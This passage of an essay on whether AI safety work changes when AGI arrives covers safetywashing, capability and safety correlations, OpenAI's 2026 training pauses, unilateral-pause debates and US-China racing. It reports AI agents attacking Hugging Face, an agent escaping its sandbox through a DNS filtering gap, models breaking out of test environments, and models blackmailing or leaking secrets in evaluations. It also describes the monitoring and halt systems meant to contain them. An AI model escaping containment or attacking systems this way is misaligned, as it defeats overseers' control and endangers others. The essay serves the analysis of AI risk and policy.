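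| Doesn't simply repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
| Lacks knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −88% to −81% |

Ren and colleagues found that scores on about half the safety tests they examined closely tracked capability. A company can raise its scores on those tests by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress in safety, which they call "safetywashing". They advise safety researchers to focus on problems that will remain or get worse as models grow.

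A high correlation shows that more capable models score better, but not that every method for raising the score makes a model more capable. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on the test of common misconceptions, and the gain didn't come from a bigger model, since both started from the same pretrained model. Ren and colleagues also count research on supervising superhuman AI as closely tied to capability, because its usual tests are hard science and reading questions. But researchers use those questions to study whether a person can check a stronger model's answers, which a model's own score doesn't measure.

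Later studies test how models behave when they can take actions, and most find only a weak link between safety and capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of how readily models use dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of about 0.10 between how highly users rate a model and how safely it behaves. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which uses scenarios about human rights, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm.

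Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Models that did better on two general-knowledge exams were also better at customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60), but they were more likely to blackmail people or leak secrets in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safe behaviour). With 40 models, the second correlation shrank to −0.16, so more capable models may not behave less safely. All these figures need caution, because an apparent trade-off the researchers had earlier seen between two safety tests among 7 models vanished when they had 18.

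They also found that models with similar knowledge differed widely in safety depending on which company had made them. This suggests that a company can make a model safer without making it more capable. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, also suggests this. Safety-specific training made agents much less vulnerable than growth in capability alone would predict.

*LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long computer tasks, is an exception because the stronger models were generally safer. Some of the risks in those tasks come from carelessness, such as acting on an unchecked assumption, and more capable agents make fewer such mistakes. Capability seems to help less when the danger is that a model is willing to do harm.

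### Alignment as a competitive advantage

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, argued in 2023 that alignment could decide who wins the race to AGI. He thought that people who imagine AGI tend to picture today's world with one very powerful model added, and forget that everyone else will react. He expected the reaction to be clumsy but intense, as it was in the spring of 2020, when Americans went from ignoring covid to locking down within weeks. He thought boards, employees, journalists and security officials would not let a company release a system widely believed to have a 10% chance of destroying humanity.

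The alignment methods of 2023 depended on people judging a model's behaviour, which they can't do reliably once the work is beyond their understanding. A company might therefore build the most capable model and be unable to use it, while a rival with a convincing solution went ahead. Aschenbrenner added that even if this happened in only half of possible futures, alignment would be extremely valuable commercially. If he is right, more safety research would bring AGI's release forward. One reader replied that restricting development would be much harder than restricting release.

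Anthropic's releases in 2026 partly test the argument. In April the company restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability, and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. On 9 June it launched a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. Anthropic explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the new model had safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker one.

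Anthropic has kept this division. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced one underlying model with two names. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

So safeguards did help Anthropic sell a model it had thought too dangerous to offer to everyone, as Aschenbrenner would have predicted. But the company restricted Mythos without waiting for regulators or a public outcry. Its safeguards limit what users can get from the model and do little about what the model might try to do, so Anthropic reached the market without solving the problem that worried Aschenbrenner. The danger may also have been less than it seemed. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put the model about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting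 software flaws, but concluded that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

The public waited about two months for Mythos, and Anthropic may have needed part of that time for ordinary reasons such as cutting costs. Anthropic had already built the model, and limiting who could use it did not prevent the company from training the next one. The case is much better evidence that safety can determine when a product goes on sale than that it determines when somebody builds AGI.

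### When a safety failure stops the work

OpenAI paused part of its own research twice in 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, attributed the first pause to an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in the company's Preparedness Framework.

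Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped research jobs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it studied how models behaved in smaller runs. In mid-August, many jobs involving Astra were still waiting to meet the new security rules. OpenAI wrote that meeting these rules had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

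刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports that Altman still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones. Some readers suspected that the pause was marketing or an excuse for training runs that had gone badly, and outsiders have no good way to rule this out. But the pause came at an awkward time. Investors were already disappointed by OpenAI's growth, and its operating loss had risen from $9.3 billion in the first quarter to $12.3 billion in the second.

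OpenAI also began to monitor its models much more closely. Detectors now check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), staff must pause the run if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false.

The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers. If the same increase applied to all of a company's research, and progress were proportional to computing power, a year's work would take a little over 14 months. The real delay is smaller because OpenAI monitors only part of its research this way and progress depends on more than computing power.

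The second pause followed an escape on 20 September. OpenAI was training an agent and had given it a stored copy of the web to search. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the agent found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address book, and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further. The pause ended on 1 October, 11 days after the escape.

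北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) adds that the monitoring system's alarm went off within 15 minutes and reached human reviewers three minutes later. ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public services kept running. OpenAI decided not to restart the run in which the agent had escaped, although the training had already penalised such escapes. Instead, it planned a new run with more alignment training.

By November OpenAI had cut off frontier training from the live internet and was using its strongest models to test the containment continually. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also introduced safety cases, which are written, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. A model must now pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release.

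Anthropic was less willing to stop, and said in August that it didn't need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. But its models had also broken out of test environments in three incidents, which it found by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training. Safety failures can therefore take people away from other work even at a company that doesn't announce a general pause.

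Safety work tends to slow developers down when it finds problems, provided they act on what they learn, and lets them carry on when it solves those problems. In one sense it caused the September pause, since OpenAI might not have noticed the escape without monitoring. But OpenAI wouldn't have needed to stop if it had known how to contain the agent.

### Days, months or years

These cases allow a rough estimate of how different kinds of safety work affect the pace of AI:

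| Kind of work | Effect on pace | Size so far |
|---|---|---|
| Training models to follow instructions | Faster | Days to weeks by most guesses, possibly months |
| Safeguards against misuse | Earlier release | Perhaps two months for one model |
| Monitoring and containing agents | Slower from day to day, but fewer stoppages | About 20% more computing for the monitored work |
| Tests and alarms that reveal danger | Slower, if the developer responds | Weeks at one company |
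| Resisting jailbreaks, removing knowledge of weapons | Probably little | Unmeasured |

Research on supervising AI whose work people can't check is harder to classify. Better ways of grading difficult work would help developers catch models that cheat, but would also make models more capable by giving reinforcement learning a better signal. This research probably speeds up AI, yet it may also be among the most necessary for safety, so people choosing what to work on can't judge research only by its effect on speed.

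Safety work and safety failures have both changed the pace of AI development, so AGI's arrival date is not strictly independent of safety research. But the known effects amount to days, weeks or at most some months, and they partly cancel out. Nothing up to the end of 2026 suggests that safety research has moved AGI's date by years, so treating the two as independent has been a good approximation for predicting that date.

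Safety research's effect on when AGI arrives may become more significant. If AGI is two or three years away, as Hassabis expects, a three-month delay is about a tenth of the remaining time. The effect could also become much larger if companies kept the kind of promise Kaplan describes, which ties capability limits to safety milestones.

OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, and some of its research continued throughout. Even a complete stop of that length would have delayed AGI by the full 25 days only if OpenAI was going to build it first and no other company was close behind.

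## If one company stops, will others build it anyway?

Many people conclude that a careful developer should join the race to build AGI, since others would build it at about the same time anyway.

### An old excuse

Philosophers argued about this kind of reasoning long before anyone applied it to AI. In 1973 Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons but could get a job developing them. George's family needs the money, and if he refuses, the laboratory will hire someone who will pursue the research much more eagerly. Anyone who judges acts purely by their results seems bound to tell George to take the job. Williams thought this view left out the special responsibility people have for what they themselves do.

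Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) examines the excuse in its title. Glover cared about results, so he had to take the excuse seriously, but he thought people who use it often overlook some of the results. For example, one person's refusal may encourage others to refuse. He also argued that people share responsibility for a harm even when each person's part is too small to notice. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's plate of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every plate. Nobody could notice the loss of one bean, but the villagers go just as hungry. If AGI turns out to be harmful, an engineer who brought it forward by a few minutes will share responsibility in much the same way as one of these bandits.

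A developer that others would fully replace seems to have an excuse, since it adds no harm. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) describes two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference to whether he died. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. On this view, if several companies build a dangerous AGI, the fact that the others would have built it anyway doesn't excuse any of them.

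Parfit's argument works against a developer who claims to make no difference. Neither shooter in his example improved the man's chances, so the argument works less well against a developer who claims to make things better, as George might. To judge that claim, we need to know how long a careful developer's departure would delay AGI, and how much safer AGI would be if the developer stayed.

### How long a delay one exit would cause

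Suppose four developers are working on AGI independently, each with the same chance of succeeding in any given month, and the expected wait for the first success is two years. Each would take eight years on average alone. If one stops, the expected wait for the other three is 8/3 years, about 2.67, so AGI arrives eight months later on average. If there were ten developers and the expected wait were still two years, each would take twenty years on average alone. If one stopped, the other nine would take 20/9 years on average, about 2.22, which is a delay of less than three months.

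The eight-month delay is an average over two outcomes. Three times out of four, the developer that stopped would not have been first, and its exit would change nothing. The rest of the time, someone else would take another 2.67 years on average to build AGI. Shelly Kagan (2011) made a similar point about buying chickens. One purchase seldom changes how many chickens a shop orders, but when it does, the order changes by a whole crate, so it would be a mistake to count the average effect of a purchase as zero.

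When a developer closes, its staff and investors may go to its rivals, which shortens the delay. If the rivals had been copying its results, they will also slow down, which lengthens the delay. For n developers with an expected wait of T, the new expected wait is

T × n / ((n − 1 + f) × (1 − s))

Here f is the fraction of the departing developer's research capacity that moves to rivals, and s is the fraction by which the rivals slow down because they have less to copy. With four developers and a wait of two years, the results are as follows:

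| What happens when one developer stops | Expected wait | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | 2.67 years | 8 months |
| Half its capacity moves to rivals | 2.29 years | 3 months |
| All its capacity moves to rivals | 2 years | None |
| Rivals slow by a quarter | 3.56 years | 19 months |
| Half its capacity moves, and rivals slow by a quarter | 3.05 years | 13 months |

Nobody has measured f or s for AI companies. Copying certainly happens, though, and some forecasters think it would still matter if a whole country slowed down. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that if American companies held back, Chinese companies would also progress more slowly, because they would have worse algorithms to steal and weaker models to distil (distilling means training a model on another model's outputs).

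The calculation probably also exaggerates the delay because it treats the developers as independent and gives a company that has worked for ten years the same chance of success next month as one that started yesterday. Real developers build on their past work, use similar chips and adopt the same methods at about the same time. If they are all moving along one path, and the closest rival would need two months to reach the leader's present level, the leader would delay AGI by about two months if it stopped, unless rivals depend on copying it, and a company in third place would cause no delay by stopping.

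In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot Claude but held it back, partly for fear of setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race began anyway. Anthropic's restraint delayed popular chatbots by a few months at most. But Anthropic withheld only a product and kept training models, so the case is weaker evidence of what would happen if a company stopped research.

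The replaceability reading is therefore roughly right for a company in a close race with many others, but wrong for a leader that the rest depend on. The same arithmetic applies to joining. If a fourth independent developer enters a race among three, the expected wait in the example falls from 2.67 years to 2. A company can use replaceability to excuse joining only if its leaving would also change little.

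### What a careful developer might add

Suppose the careful developer among the four would build an AGI with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and each of the other three would build one with a 40% chance. If the careful developer stays, it builds AGI first a quarter of the time, and the overall risk is 35%. If it leaves, the risk is 40%, but the others take eight months longer. Leaving is better if safety researchers can use those eight months to lower the risk by more than five percentage points. If half of the careful developer's capacity moves to rivals, the researchers have only a little over three months to do this.

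This leaves out the developer's effect on how its rivals behave, which is the main part of Anthropic's case for existing. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Dario Amodei explains that he came to see the danger of AI as something developers could change, rather than a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong.

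Amodei thought a careful company could lower the risk from the whole industry. If it published its safety methods, others could adopt them, and if it treated safety as a selling point, others would have to compete on safety too. He calls this the "race to the top" and insists that it doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

Amodei gives an example from recruitment. Many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. Whenever one of them accepts a job, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down about the practice that persuaded them. Once a few people have done this, he writes, other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but warns in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name a practice they don't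 much care about, giving the other company a false impression of how much it matters.

There is some public evidence of a race to the top. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published a similar document the following May. But governments were also asking for such policies at the time, so Anthropic's example doesn't fully explain them. Companies also copy one another in lowering their standards, and OpenAI's 2025 clause about less careful rivals allows it to do so. A critic of Anthropic on LessWrong grants in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) that the company has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

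Amodei admits that a company can do more to raise other companies' standards when it leads, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has managed this tension imperfectly and made many mistakes, and that it has sometimes given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. In a footnote, he adds that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading.

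Mowshowitz uses that footnote against Amodei, arguing that if a company can set an example from second place, it doesn't need to push the frontier forward to do so. He argues that by competing for the lead, Anthropic encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and he considers even Anthropic's own standards badly inadequate. However, a company in second place would probably have less revenue and less influence over governments, and Amodei could reply that both are among the things he is trying to use.

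### Amodei's plan to slow down

Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026. He feared that in six to twelve months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over "the entire internet" with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

His plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. He compares these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The other two steps are agreements to limit the pace of AI, first within democratic countries and then with authoritarian states, whose compliance would be hard to verify.

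Amodei distinguishes slowing down from a pause, because companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe. He compares studying alignment on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but calls present models an almost endless gold mine for research. He believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

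In November he added an outline for legislation. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and let evaluators in. The government would limit the overall pace of development. Companies would also have to wait, initially 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable new model to help build later ones.

Anthropic also promised to try a waiting period of 14 days by itself. Eli Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, estimated the effects in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026):

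| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day waiting period | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from wide ranges, and they assume that developers keep to the waiting period the whole time AI is speeding up AI research. Lifland estimates that postponing one pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. If Anthropic waits and its rivals don't, the world gains at most the length of Anthropic's lead, plus any slowdown among companies that copy it.

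Amodei still regards a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Only the first reason depends on whether others would build AI if one company stopped. The other two would count against a pause even if every developer agreed to it.

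Lifland doubts that one or two extra years would be enough to make the risk as small as Amodei hopes to make it. He thinks that would take many years of slower progress. They therefore disagree about alignment as well as about what competitors would do.

Many employees of frontier AI companies share Amodei's worry about acting alone. In July 2026, 1,386 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI. The signers wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. They were in a good position to see that pressure, but their claim also gives their own employers an excuse for not slowing down.

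### The statement against Anthropic

Anthropic began selling shares to the public on 19 November 2026. It raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest such sale in history, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. The day before, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research and advocacy group, had published a protest against the company. More than 1,000 people signed it within a week.

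*The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026) accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could escape human control. Its signers say that Anthropic uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees, has quietly weakened its safety pledges, and has lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

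The signers include Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where people have warned about superintelligence for years. They also include Guillaume Verdon, who is known for wanting AI to advance faster. The statement could attract such different people because it leaves open whether AI development should stop. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls the coalition "rare".

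The complaint about weakened pledges has a clear basis, since in February Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone. But the statement is a much weaker answer to the replaceability argument, because it doesn't discuss what would happen if Anthropic withdrew. Amodei could accept that his company is racing and still argue that the others would race without it. However, raising $81 billion by promising growth makes it harder for a company to stop later, and shows its rivals how much money there is to win.

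### Stopping alone or saving the lead

Two weeks before the statement, people who worry about AI risk began a long argument about whether companies should stop even if their rivals don't. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander started it with *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026). SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", is his name for the view that companies convinced of the danger must stop whatever their rivals do, that their employees, even those who work on alignment, should quit, and that countries should restrict AI without waiting for others.

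Alexander compares two plans, which he adapts from several by the AI Futures Project. Plan A is a global pause, preferably lasting decades. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a version where the world delays superintelligence until 2040. Plan C applies if nobody achieves such a pause. The companies that take alignment most seriously stay ahead of the others until they are about to build superintelligence. Then they stop together and use their lead for alignment research, which Alexander calls burning the lead. Just before a less careful company catches up, they release a superintelligence that they hope is aligned.

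He wants the companies to wait until the last moment so that they can use very advanced AI to help with alignment research. He calls the plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one without a global pause. He thinks AI safety advocates should try for Plan A and keep Plan C as a backup. A careful company that stops now loses the lead that Plan C needs, and if its alignment researchers quit, it can do less alignment research with whatever lead it has.

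The economics blogger Nicholas Decker agrees. In *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026), he argues that safety measures are expensive and that a company can afford them only if it has a lead and some market power. He writes that if the leading companies paused now, trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. He expects no realistic path to human extinction for at least three years and thinks a pause in 2026 would look silly in hindsight, much as OpenAI's 2019 decision to withhold GPT-2 does to him now. (Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though he says his views are independent.) His argument rests as much on timing as on competition, and METR's findings about faster AI research make his confidence in three safe years look excessive.

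Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of Resolution and a signer of the statement against Anthropic, thinks Alexander argued against a weak version of a unilateral pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a pause that a company would end if nobody else joined it. A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic would announce that it had stopped frontier training, and perhaps smaller capabilities experiments. It would define the pause in whatever way suited its own teams, then invite other companies and governments to help improve the definition. Its capabilities researchers would move to alignment or products instead of losing their jobs.

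This plan avoids much of the damage that Alexander fears. In the calculation above, f would be small because the company would keep its staff and still earn money from its existing models. If the others carried on, it would resume training with a smaller lead and more alignment research done.

Irving also disputes the idea that a company would be more willing to promise to pause if others do than to pause unconditionally. To keep a conditional promise, the company has to decide whether its rivals have really paused, or would if it did. The evidence for this is ambiguous, and Irving doesn't think companies usually act on ambiguous evidence. Rivals can much more easily see that a company has already stopped.

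Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), thinks the sides differ less in practice than they seem to. He agrees with Alexander that Plan A may well fail and that much of humanity's chance of survival may depend on something else. He also accepts that extreme versions of stopping alone could damage Plan C, but he expects reasonable versions to help both plans. He rejects the idea that every person or organisation must divide its effort between the plans just because the world as a whole should.

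### Would others follow?

A unilateral pause is worth much more if it persuades other developers to join. When OpenAI paused part of its research in August 2026, Anthropic said it had no need to slow down. This is weak evidence against Irving's proposal, because OpenAI paused to fix its own security and did not invite others to join.

Companies have followed one another on smaller matters than stopping. After Anthropic said it would admit outside evaluators, the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments, recommended similar steps across the industry. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that six American companies, including OpenAI and Google, signed it on 29 September. The president encouraged them, and none had to give up its competitive position.

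Even a modest chance of success could make Irving's pause worthwhile. Suppose a company stops for two weeks. It loses half a month of its lead if nobody follows, but everyone gains six months for safety work if the others stop too. If all months are equally useful, the company should try when the chance that the others follow is above about 8%. If a month of lead just before superintelligence is worth five times as much as a month today, because researchers will have better AI to help them, the chance has to be above about 29%. These figures are invented, but they show why people who expect late alignment research to be much more productive are slower to support a pause now.

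A pause might also work through public opinion. On 9 September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, announced on X that he had resigned because AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the post went viral and that public attention to AI risk rose sharply in the following days. Mowshowitz thinks people who quit and raise the alarm obviously have an effect. But no frontier company stopped because Coxon left, and it is unclear how much of the attention was due to him, because company leaders were calling for a slowdown in the same days.

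### Would the company spend its lead on safety?

Alexander's backup plan depends on using up a lead, and he gives leads of six months and two months as examples. CA23 expects Anthropic's lead to be less than one month. If Amodei is right that researchers need an extra year or two, a one-month lead would be enough only if AI made alignment research at least twelve times as fast. If Lifland is right that they need many years, the speed-up would have to be much larger.

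A company would also have to know when to stop. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes three abilities that developers need: making new capabilities safe, judging how dangerous a development is, and holding back when safety requires it. (Joe Carlsmith is a philosopher at Anthropic but was writing for himself.) Using up its lead would test all three of a company's abilities within weeks. A company that underestimated the danger would stop too late, and one that stopped too early would run out of time before its AI was good enough to help.

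The company would be most tempted to continue at that point, with the most valuable product in the world almost ready, rivals a few weeks behind, and shareholders who had paid for growth. Anthropic might still stop, since it has said it would consider a delay if it were leading and the risk were significant, and as a public benefit corporation it has a legal purpose besides profit. But it has never had to keep such an expensive promise, and outsiders are less willing to rely on it because it dropped its earlier commitment.

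Alexander's plan only requires the company to offer a better chance than its competitors, not to be completely trustworthy, so it is a reasonable backup if the company really has a lead. It is a weaker reason for a company to accelerate now, because accelerating adds to the danger immediately and the company may never get the chance to use its lead for safety.

### May anyone build what might kill everyone?

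Some of the critics would object to Plan C even if they accepted all of Alexander's predictions. Mowshowitz thinks building something that might kill everyone is the kind of act deontologists have in mind when they say certain acts are wrong whatever their results. He isn't a deontologist himself, but he says anyone building such a thing needs an extremely good reason not to stop.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, bases his objection on Alexander's earlier writing. Alexander used to argue that people should prefer methods that work better for those who are right, such as logical debate, over methods that work equally well for everyone, such as violence. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) argues that racing to superintelligence is the opposite of that ideal. Buterin thinks Plan C rests on the belief that "we are the good guys", which people on any side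 can hold about themselves. He judges a plan by whether the world would be better if everyone acted on the same rule. If four developers each race because they think they are the most careful, at least three are wrong, and together they create the race they all say they fear.

Alexander replied that his first choice is a pause by everyone, and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. If both attempts fail, he doesn't think the better side should surrender. He supports the Democrats as the lesser evil in American politics, and wouldn't ask them to drop out of an election and let the Republicans win. He hates war, but he wouldn't ask Ukrainians to desert their army.

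Ben Pace, who helps to run LessWrong, thinks these comparisons leave out what is peculiar about AI, and he offers others in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026). In one, drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the government of Mexico. A group of citizens raises a militia to do it first, promising to arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the citizens' militia or arrest it too.

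The two sets of comparisons differ in who makes the decision. Pace puts the reader in the place of a government strong enough to stop both groups, which makes it easy to say that the government should. Alexander's Ukrainians have no authority above them that can stop the war. Part of this ethical disagreement is therefore about whether any authority will be able to stop all the developers.

Even if everyone agreed on that, they could still disagree about whether a careful developer should take part. In the earlier example, the developer could reduce the overall risk from 40% to 35% by taking part, if the extra time gained by leaving did no good. But it would have to accept a one-in-four chance of winning with a system that has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. Someone who cares only about the overall risk would want the developer to take part, while someone who agrees with Williams that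 people are specially responsible for what they do themselves might refuse, just as George might refuse to make the weapons.

Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that people couldn't build AI safely, so he doesn't claim that a good cause would justify building it whatever the risk. His critics want to know how much danger it would take to convince him.

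## Could the United States and China slow down together?

A government can order its companies to stop, so competition among American companies can't make AGI inevitable unless the American government has a reason to let them continue. The reason people usually give is that neither the United States nor China will hold back while the other might get ahead, and that nobody can force both to. This is the strongest support for the view that AGI is inevitable, because nearly all frontier developers are in these two countries.

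### Why a state might race

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024), which he published after leaving OpenAI. He expects AI to take over AI research and make many years of progress in one or two. He thinks a country that had superintelligence even a year or two before its rivals would have a military advantage like the one the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991, when it won the ground war in 100 hours. He writes that "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

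Aschenbrenner takes the risk of losing control of AI seriously, and treats it as another reason to race. He argues that a country with a two-year lead, unlike one with a two-month lead, could spend several months on alignment at the most dangerous moment. He considers an early treaty unrealistic, because a country that broke it might reach superintelligence before anyone could respond. He would offer China a deal only once the United States was clearly going to win.

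AI companies make a similar case. Anthropic says that democracies must lead in AI so they can shape the rules for it, and that they mainly need to avoid wasting their advantage in computing power, or compute.

In September 2026, President Trump gave a simpler reason. After a three-day summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He likened fears of AI to climate change and other things he has called hoaxes, and said he would "rather not integrate" with China "because we're leading by a lot". Aschenbrenner wants a lead partly so that the country can use the extra time for safety work, but Trump sees no danger that would justify doing so.

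Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, also wants the United States to stay ahead. The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026) reports that he put the American lead at about six months and warned against keeping it at the expense of safety.

### Why a state might not

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and a founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against uncontrolled AI, objects in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that arguments like Aschenbrenner's assume the winner will control its AGI. He argues that if developers are closer to building AGI than to controlling it, the country that builds it first loses along with everyone else.

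Tegmark suggests that each government set safety standards for its own companies, as it does for medicines and aircraft, and let them compete to build AI tools that people can control. Either country could begin without trusting the other. The Chinese Communist Party has its own reasons to stop a Chinese company from building something that could take power from the Party.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) concede more to supporters of racing. They accept at first that AGI may come soon and would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world. They then model the choice facing two countries as a payoff matrix and change it in three steps. The numbers below are one country's payoffs, and only their order matters.

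| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of people who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Count the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubt that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Count the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced.

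A race has a lower value in the second row because racing makes several catastrophes more likely, and alignment would prevent only one of them. A country could misuse even a perfectly obedient AGI, and a rival might start a war to stop the country from finishing one. AI that could locate nuclear submarines, or that left generals less time to decide, would make nuclear war more likely. Racing also weakens safety research. If it doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. Tests that reveal danger are of little use if the country won't stop in response.

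In the third row, racing alone is worth less because a small lead may not be enough to dominate anyone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI companies can't yet protect their models from theft by a powerful state, and that a country about to fall under a rival's control might sabotage or bomb the rival's data centres. Even so, a country still never does worse by racing. It does equally well either way if its rival holds back, and better by racing if its rival races.

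The argument therefore depends on the last row, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, a game in which each player's best choice is to do what the other does. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that its rival will too. But if both expect a race, both will race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because cooperation would reduce the dangers and the tension between the two countries. A country can count on that benefit only if it can tell whether its rival is cheating.

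They also mention, but leave aside, the possibility that the catastrophes of a race would be worse than domination by a rival. If "both race" in the last row fell to −1, holding back would be the better choice whatever the other country did. So countries that believed Tegmark about the danger would hardly need a treaty.

They don't say whether a country should race if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. They argue that nobody has that certainty, and that a country that races makes its rival more likely to race.

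### Six months of research, nine times the compute

Trump and Sullivan both say the United States is ahead, and outside estimates support this. Dan Wang, in *America and China* (Hoover Institution, Freedom Frequency), puts American companies six to nine months ahead, with roughly seven times as much compute. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77% of compute capacity and China 12%, or about 6.4 times as much.

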